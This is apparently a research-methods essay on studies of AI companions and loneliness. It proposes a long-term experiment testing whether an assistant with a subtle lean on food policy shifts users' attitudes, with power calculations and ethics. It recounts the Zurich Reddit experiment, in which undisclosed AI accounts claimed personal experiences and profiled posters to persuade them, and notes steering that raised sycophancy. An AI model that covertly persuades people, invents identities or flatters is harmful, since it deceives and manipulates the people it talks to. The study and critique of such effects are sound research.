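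Comparing Replika users with people who played word games controls for holidays and seasons, which affect both groups. But only 78 Replika users and 77 word-game players finished, so the margin of error is about 0.31 SD. An effect three times as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found could have gone unnoticed, so the result doesn't contradict theirs.

Unequal dropout adds further uncertainty. The Replika group lost 12 of its 90 people and the word-game group lost 16 of its 93. If answers follow a bell curve, trimming the Replika group by Lee's method to correct for this four-point difference could move an estimate by up to about 0.10 SD in either direction. That possible bias is as large as the effect that matters, even though losing 15 per cent of people over three weeks is not unusual for an online study.

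The people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also used AI differently. About 84 per cent said they used it mostly for productivity, and they met more people in person while they were without it. If AI makes people lonelier because they ask it questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, a trial that adds ten minutes with an AI companion to an otherwise unchanged day would not detect the effect.

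Guingrich and Graziano did find one difference between their groups, which was that the Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. Five measures in three follow-up surveys make 15 comparisons, and about one of those would be significant by chance alone. Two significant differences in a row on the same measure are somewhat better evidence than one. But the questions were about what people wanted "right now", so they were designed to record a passing state, and the difference disappeared while people were still using the chatbot.

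Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered another survey. Only 14 of the Replika users had kept using the chatbot at all, while 40 of the word-game players had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano take this as evidence that the chatbot was no more habit-forming than the games.

Most of the Replika group had stopped using the app, which helps in studying lasting change because any remaining difference in their social lives would be unlikely to depend on recent conversations. The follow-up survey asked about social health and the desire for company, but its published analysis covers only whether people kept up their daily task.

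### Why heavy users are a different question

Fang and colleagues found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month and spent less time with others than people who used it less. They also reported more emotional dependence and more problematic use. These associations held after adjusting for participants' scores at the first measurement.

The researchers asked everyone to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and people decided whether to talk for longer. Average use ranged from 1 minute a day to almost 28. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week of the trial might well have talked to the chatbot for longer and felt lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't correct for that. To find out the effect of longer use, researchers would have to randomly assign people to, say, 5 or 25 minutes a day.

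The comparison between voice and text in this trial may also be biased, despite random assignment. Fang and colleagues report that people with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after adjusting for how long each person talked. But voice made people talk for longer, at 5.6 minutes a day with a neutral voice and 6.2 with an expressive one, compared with 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the assignment changed can create a difference where there is none.

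Suppose voice adds one minute a day to everyone's use and has no effect on loneliness, while people who are growing lonelier tend to use the AI for longer. A person who talks for six minutes by voice would have typed for five. Adjusting for time compares this person with someone who types for six minutes, who is therefore likely to be growing lonelier. If each extra minute is associated with 0.05 points more loneliness, voice will appear to reduce loneliness by 0.05 points. Comparing the groups as assigned, without this adjustment, avoids the problem.

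Guingrich and Graziano's main positive finding is also an association. People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.52. The paper presents this as a likely mechanism by which chatbots affect social life. But the study did not randomly assign people to see the chatbot as humanlike, and both measures were people's own ratings in the same surveys.

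The control group gives a reason for doubt. Among people who played word games, the correlation between seeing the games as humanlike and reporting an effect on relationships was 0.33. Word games are unlikely to affect relationships by seeming human, so part of this correlation probably comes from how people use rating scales. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will rate both the game's human qualities and its helpfulness highly. Scores on a separate social health scale, which asked about people's lives without mentioning the chatbot, were not significantly related to how humanlike people thought the chatbot was.

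### The same people a year later

Chandra and colleagues' experiment has the longest follow-up of these studies. Of its 149 participants, 89 used a chatbot for social and emotional purposes every day for five weeks in the summer of 2024, while the other 60 used AI as they normally would. The daily users became more attached to their chatbots, but their dependence did not measurably increase. A year later, 114 participants, about three-quarters of each group, answered another survey.

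No difference between the groups was statistically significant after a correction for testing several outcomes, which included attitudes to AI, dependence, loneliness and motivation for using AI. *Early Signals* interprets this as meaning that the five weeks had no detectable effect, and combines the two groups in the rest of its analysis.

That is a reasonable way to handle the data, but it isn't evidence that nothing lasted. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the margin of error on a difference is about 0.38 SD, and the observed differences were as large as 0.43 SD. Loneliness was higher in the group that had used a chatbot every day, and that difference would have been statistically significant if it had been the only one tested. It may well be due to chance, but the study would almost certainly have missed a lasting effect of 0.10 SD.

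Both groups also went on using AI as they liked during the year. The follow-up can therefore test whether five extra weeks of emotional conversations had a lasting effect. It can't test what a year of AI use does, because these 114 people have no comparison group for that question.

One substantial change over the year was the rise in the share of people reporting a mental-health condition, from 47 per cent to 68 per cent. Twenty-five people reported a condition for the first time, and only two stopped reporting one. Dropout can't explain the rise, because both percentages describe the same 114 people. Careless answers alone can't explain it either, because they would have moved people in both directions.

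AI use is one of several possible causes. Some people may have become ill, or received a diagnosis for a problem they already had. If participants took the question to be about their whole lives, the total could only go up. Five weeks of a study about emotions, with repeated questions about loneliness and stress, may also have made people readier to describe themselves as having a condition. This effect, which would be panel conditioning or response shift, could have occurred in both groups. *Early Signals* found no association between AI use and reporting a condition at the follow-up, though the question was a single item and the sample was small.

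A change in the same panel's questionnaire also made one comparison impossible. In 2024 participants reported how often they used each of five AI services on a five-point scale, but in 2025 the list had 13 services and the scale had eight points. The researchers were therefore right not to calculate whether use had gone up, and nobody can relate changes in these people's attitudes to changes in how much they used AI.

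The paper's central finding is that people with stronger motivations for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives. It helps that the researchers measured motivation first, but they measured problematic use only in 2025, so some people may already have had the problem in 2024.

In the same survey, problematic use correlated most strongly with using AI for emotional purposes, at 0.69. Part of that correlation probably comes from overlap between the questions. People counted as emotional users if they agreed that they used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties, and the researchers based their measure of problematic use on a scale that includes turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who does this will score higher on both measures, whether or not the habit causes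 them trouble.

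## A study design with its numbers worked out

No experiment so far has combined months of everyday AI use with several follow-ups on people's attitudes after they stopped. Such an experiment could give British adults who already use an AI assistant most days either an assistant that leans towards government action on food policy or an even-handed one for six months. It could test whether the leaning assistant raises support for a sugar tax by at least 0.05 SD relative to the even-handed one, and whether part of the rise remains nine months after people stop.

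Because the study compares two versions of an assistant, it measures only how an assistant's lean affects people and would miss any effect the two versions share. But almost everyone in both groups uses the assistant they were given, so the study can be much smaller than one that compares AI use with no AI use.

### The protocol

| When | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 and 4 | Two baseline surveys ask five questions about the tax, among dozens on other subjects | Two rounds average out random error |
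| Weeks 6 and 7 | Everyone tries the even-handed version | People who won't use it leave before random assignment, when their leaving can't bias the comparison |
| Week 8 | Researchers randomly assign 9,200 people to the two versions | Only chance differences remain between the groups |
| The next six months | People use the assistant for their own purposes and get one suggested topic a week | Use stays natural, but food policy comes up sometimes |
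| The week after use ends | First follow-up | The last conversation is no longer fresh |
| Three months after use ends | Second follow-up | A fading effect starts to look different from one that has levelled off |
| Nine months after use ends | Third follow-up, with a petition at the end | Most temporary effects should have gone |

The long values questionnaire appears only in the first and last surveys. Every survey includes a question about daylight saving time as a check. Afterwards, both groups will go back to commercial assistants, whose leanings should affect them alike.

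### Making two versions that differ in one way

The leaning version gives the case for government action first and in more detail whenever food policy comes up. Everything it presents as fact has to be true, and it gives the other side if the user asks. On all other subjects, the two versions behave the same way.

This is hard to arrange. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and style, and varied only the instructions on how to respond to the user's views. They then checked the replies by computer and asked participants how validating or challenging their chatbot had been.

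But users can talk a model out of its instructions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared instructions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They simulated users who asked the model to change its style halfway through a conversation. Models given instructions moved by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of how much they sought a relationship with the user, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25.

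Steering can change more than the intended property. Over the full range that Kirk and colleagues tested, making the model seek a closer relationship also raised its sycophancy score from 37 to 89 per cent. Giving an assistant a lean on food policy might likewise make it sound more confident or caring. To check for this before the main study, about 300 people should rate conversations with both versions for lean, warmth, clarity and helpfulness, much as 297 people did for Kirk and colleagues.

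The model's lean should also be realistic, because a stronger lean doesn't always have a larger effect. In one four-week trial, people became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model and less attached to the most extreme one.

### How many people it takes

The usual target is 80 per cent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators* use the standard formula for comparing two averages. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, adapted it for studies that adjust for baseline answers:

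people per arm = 15.7 × (1 − R²) / d²

An arm is one of the randomly assigned groups, d is the effect in SDs, and R² is the share of the variance in follow-up answers that baseline answers explain. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance threshold and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. With an R² of 0.5, an effect of 0.10 SD needs:

15.7 × 0.5 / 0.10² = 785 people per arm

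Halving the effect quadruples the number. The table counts only people who answer the follow-up.

| Effect to detect | R² = 0.25 | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,180 | 785 | 300 |
| 0.05 SD | 4,710 | 3,140 | 1,190 |
| 0.034 SD | 10,200 | 6,800 | 2,600 |

The last row uses the effect Kalla found from eight weeks of covert persuasion. If his three groups were equal in size and R² was 0.5, his experiment had at least 80 per cent power only for effects of about 0.09 SD or larger.

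The figures in the outer columns come from Broockman and colleagues' study of attitudes to abortion. Baseline answers explained an average of 25 per cent of the variance in later answers to a single question, and 81 per cent when they combined many questions into an index. Using the index therefore requires about a quarter as many people as using a single question. Counting on 81 per cent here would be rash, because their follow-ups came within weeks and this study's last one comes more than a year after the baseline.

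If R² turns out lower than 0.5, the team can recruit more people without invalidating the experiment. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) describes how to update the sample size partway through a trial without finding out who is in which group. The team would estimate R² from both groups together, so nobody could add people because the result was nearly significant.

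The proposed study would recruit 4,600 people per arm, of whom about 3,450 would remain after 25 per cent attrition. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, but would give only a 50 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD.

The 25 per cent is a guess, and retention varies widely between studies. About 91 per cent of the people who started using Kirk and colleagues' chatbots remained after four weeks, and Broockman and colleagues report re-interview rates of about 75 per cent. But the Character.AI panel in *Living with AI Companions* kept only 37 per cent of its members for a year. That rate would leave 1,700 people per arm, enough to detect effects of 0.07 SD or more. Paying people properly for the last survey is probably a better use of money than recruiting more of them at the start.

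### Using the people who raise the subject

Most people will hardly discuss food policy, even with suggestions. If only a fifth discuss it, and the AI's lean shifts their attitudes by 0.20 SD, the average effect across all participants is 0.04 SD. Detecting that would take about 4,900 people per arm.

The two versions behave identically until a person first asks about food policy, so the version someone has can't influence whether they ask. Researchers can therefore fairly compare the people who asked in one arm with the people who asked in the other. Comparing people who discussed the tax with people who didn't would be misleading, because they differ in other ways.

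Broockman and colleagues used the same idea when they had canvassers talk to the comparison group about recycling, which let them identify the people in both groups who would open the door. With such a comparison, the number of people needed rises with 1/A rather than 1/A², where A is the share of people the treatment reaches.

In this example, detecting an effect of 0.20 SD requires about 196 people per arm who raised the subject, or about 980 per arm in total, instead of 4,900. With the planned sample, about 690 people per arm would have raised it, enough to detect an effect of 0.11 SD among them. This analysis requires a record of what people discussed, and it is valid only if the versions are identical until the subject comes up.

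### What encouragement would cost

To learn what AI use as a whole does, researchers would have to encourage a random half of participants to use an assistant. In the earlier example, encouragement changed whether 40 per cent of people used one, which diluted an effect of 0.10 SD on those people to a difference of 0.04 SD between the groups. Detecting that difference takes:

785 / 0.40² = 4,900 people per arm

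With 25 per cent attrition, the study has to start with about 6,500 people per arm, or 13,000 in total. Most of the increase from 785 to 6,500 is needed because encouragement changes how much AI is used by only a small share of people. That share is difficult to raise when so many already have an assistant.

### Supporting a finding of no meaningful change

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that AI use had no effect, because the study may have been too small to detect one. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that no study can show an effect is exactly zero. Researchers can only rule out effects larger than some limit, so they have to decide in advance how large an effect would matter.

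The limit proposed here is 0.05 SD, about as much as attitudes in Lersch's panels changed in seven years. That is a judgement, and someone who worries about close elections might reasonably choose a smaller figure. The study supports "no meaningful change" if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. For an 80 per cent chance of this when the true effect is zero, the formula is:

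people per arm = 17.1 × (1 − R²) / limit²

= 17.1 × 0.5 / 0.05² = about 3,400

The planned 3,450 is just enough. But if the true effect is 0.02 SD, which is also too small to matter by this standard, the chance of ruling out a meaningful effect falls to 54 per cent.

An encouragement design that could rule out an effect of 0.05 SD on people whose use changed would be almost unaffordable. It would have to rule out a difference of 0.02 SD between the groups, because encouragement changes only some people's use. That would take about 21,000 people per arm at follow-up.

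### What a smaller study could detect

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people in three arms of 200 to 300 each. Two arms would get an AI assistant, and in one of them the assistant would be instructed to present several perspectives. The main outcomes would be positions on 8 to 10 policy areas and hostility between supporters of different parties.

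If a quarter of the participants dropped out and R² was 0.5, the study would have 80 per cent power to detect differences of 0.19 to 0.23 SD between two arms. Those differences are more than half the effect of Kalla's single open conversation, so the study could detect a large influence, but it would have at most a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 SD.

A significant result would also be hard to interpret. Even at the larger size, an estimate would have to be at least 0.13 SD to reach significance, so a true effect of 0.034 SD could be detected only if the study overestimated it by a factor of about four or more. An estimate of zero would still be compatible with effects of up to 0.11 SD in either direction.

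According to the proposal, people may not use the assistant consistently, and their attitudes may revert after the study. The last survey takes place at the end of the period of use, so adding participants wouldn't help detect later reversion. Still, a study of this size would be a good pilot because it could show how many people stay for six months, how often politics comes up, and what the actual R² is.

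### Rules to register in advance

Researchers can usually find some analysis that gives an interesting answer, so they should publish the order of analysis and the rules for each step before any participant gets access to the assistant.

1. **Loss of participants.** Compare response rates in the two arms, and the baseline answers of those who stayed. With 4,600 people per arm, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.8 percentage points. If the gap is larger than 2 points, calculate Lee's limits and accept only conclusions that hold at both.
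2. **Invariance.** Test whether the five questions work in the same way across waves and between arms, using anchors chosen beforehand. With 3,450 people per arm, researchers can estimate the drift in one question to within about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. If drift changes the estimated effect by more than 0.02 SD, the estimate that allows for it becomes the main result.
3. **Average effect.** Compare everyone as assigned, adjusting for both baselines, in the week after use ends.
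4. **Extremity and spread.** Compare the arms separately among people who began as supporters and as opponents, then compare the SDs. The planned sample can measure a difference in spread to within about 3 per cent.
5. **Persistence.** Repeat the comparison of averages three and nine months after use ends. Report the share remaining only if the initial effect is clearly above 0.05 SD, since dividing by a small and uncertain number gives nonsense.

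The study can use three-sided testing for the average effect. This method tests whether an effect lies below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend combining it with an ordinary significance test. The table shows the conclusion that would follow from each of four possible estimates.

| Estimated effect | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
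|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 0.07 to 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.13 | A meaningful effect |
| 0.04 SD | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.07 | An effect, but perhaps too small to matter |
| 0.03 SD | −0.00 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.06 | Undecided |
| 0.01 SD | −0.02 to 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.04 | No meaningful effect |

The first conclusion requires the whole 95 per cent interval to lie above 0.05 SD, and the last requires the whole 90 per cent interval to lie inside the range. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, the study has about an 84 per cent chance of showing that it is larger than 0.05 SD.

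The study will estimate persistence much less precisely. Suppose the effect is 0.10 SD at first and 0.05 SD three months later. If people's answers at the two follow-ups correlate at 0.75, the 95 per cent interval for the share of the effect remaining runs from about 20 to 80 per cent, so even a sample of 9,200 is too small to show whether a small effect has mostly faded or mostly lasted.

### What each pattern of results would mean

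| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 0.05 SD at all three follow-ups | The lean caused a change in support that lasted at least nine months |
| Above 0.05 SD after use ends, but within the range nine months later | The lean moved people, but too little of the change lasted to matter. People who kept using such an assistant might stay changed |
| Within the range at every follow-up | A lean this mild has no meaningful average effect on this attitude. Both versions could still have moved people by the same amount |
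| Average within the range, but supporters and opponents moved apart | The leaning version made people more extreme |
| Only the fairness question moved | People changed one belief or came to read "fair" differently, and their written explanations may show which |
| Answers on daylight saving time differ as much as answers on the tax | Something other than the lean probably separates the groups, so the study supports no causal claim |
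| No effect after use ends, but one nine months later | Chance or dropout is the likeliest cause, and the result needs repeating |

Many real results will fall between these rows. If the effect is 0.08 SD at first and the interval at nine months runs from −0.01 to 0.07 SD, the researchers should report that the lean changed people and that they don't know whether the change lasted.

### Cost and access to conversations

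Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour. At that rate, a 15-minute survey costs £3 per person. If 12,000 people answer both baseline surveys, 9,200 of them are randomly assigned, and three-quarters of those answer each follow-up, the payments come to about £134,000. Staff, recruitment fees and computing are extra.

Paying people to talk to the assistant for ten minutes every weekday for six months would cost about £260 per person, or £2.4 million in total. Letting them use it for their own purposes would cost far less and be closer to ordinary life, although some will gradually return to the product they used before.

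If the researchers run the assistant on their own computers, they can keep it unchanged for six months and keep the record of topics they need. But the assistant will be weaker than the leading ones, so people may trust it or use it less. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the open model they steered was far smaller than the leading models.

The companies behind popular assistants could do the study better than anyone. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that they hold most of the long-run conversation data. They can also assign versions at random within a product that people already use. Detecting an effect of 0.01 SD takes about 78,500 people per arm, which is more than most universities could recruit but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Because a company has a stake in the result, outside researchers should run the surveys, hold the list of who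 had which version, and have a written right to publish whatever they find.

Researchers without a company's help can ask people to donate copies of their chats. Only about half of the participants in Zhao and colleagues' stopping experiment shared their account data, and people who agree may use AI differently from those who refuse.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. For this reason, Guingrich and Graziano waited until the end of their study to ask for permission to collect chats. In the proposed six-month study, people would agree at the start to automatic recording of topics, and decide at the end whether anyone may read the conversations. They could also stop the logging at any time without penalty, which seems right even though it would leave gaps in the data.

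### The ethics of altering an assistant

The study would give 4,600 people a slanted assistant and not tell them about the slant until later. Kalla's experiment is a precedent for hiding a chatbot's aim, but a more notorious experiment shows what can go wrong.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts didn't disclose that they were AI. For some posts, a model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that the university's ethics committee approved the study, that a researcher reviewed every comment, and that the team planned to tell the community afterwards.

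*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes what followed. The team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the public in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. Of the 1,532 comments that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed, 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience, which the AI didn't have.

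The deception didn't produce very strong evidence. The researchers had to discard more than half of the 1,061 posts because people later deleted them. They measured persuasion by whether the person who wrote a post publicly marked a reply as persuasive, which may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

The most important differences are that people in the proposed study would agree to take part, know they were talking to AI, and be able to leave. The assistant would invent no identities and wouldn't build a profile of anyone to persuade them. The consent form would explain that the versions may treat some public issues differently, without naming the issues.

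It might be possible to disclose more. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people's belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by 9 points when they were told that an AI would try to persuade them, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. But that result concerns beliefs and open argument. In this study, participants who knew about a slight lean on food policy could look out for it for six months, so full disclosure could well change the result.

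The hardest problem is when to tell people about the assistant's lean. Telling them when use ends might undo the change the researchers want to track, but waiting until the last follow-up leaves them influenced without their knowledge for another nine months. By Kalla's conversion, an effect of 0.05 SD is about 1.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, or about 70 of the 4,600 people. That seems tolerable for a sugar tax, on which informed people disagree, if the assistant uses only true arguments and everyone gets the other side's case at the end. It wouldn't be tolerable for vaccines. The researchers should also commit to explaining everything early if a vote on the tax is called.

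Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm during any conversation and a full explanation at the end, and this study should provide both. An ethics committee's approval is necessary, but the Reddit case shows that it isn't enough. It would also be sensible to ask some ordinary users beforehand whether they would feel wronged by the study.

### A cheaper version

A smaller team could make one version lean towards the tax and the other against it. If each version moves people by 0.05 SD in its own direction, the groups end up 0.10 SD apart, and 785 people per arm are enough to detect that difference. Allowing for 25 per cent attrition, the study would start with about 1,050 per arm. It would survey people once before they start using the AI, again when they stop after three months, and again three months later. Survey payments would then be about £18,000 instead of £134,000.

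Opposite leans also keep the study from pushing its participants' opinions in one direction overall, though every participant now gets a slanted assistant. Without a group using an even-handed assistant, the researchers can't tell whether both leans worked or only one did. If both made people equally more favourable to the tax, the comparison would show no difference.

The shorter schedule loses more information. With only two follow-ups, researchers can't tell whether an effect is still fading or has levelled off, and three months of use may be too short for small influences to add up. With a single baseline, they also can't check how much answers vary before anyone has used the assistant. The cheaper study could show that a lean changes people and that some of the change remains three months later, but not whether it would still remain after a year.
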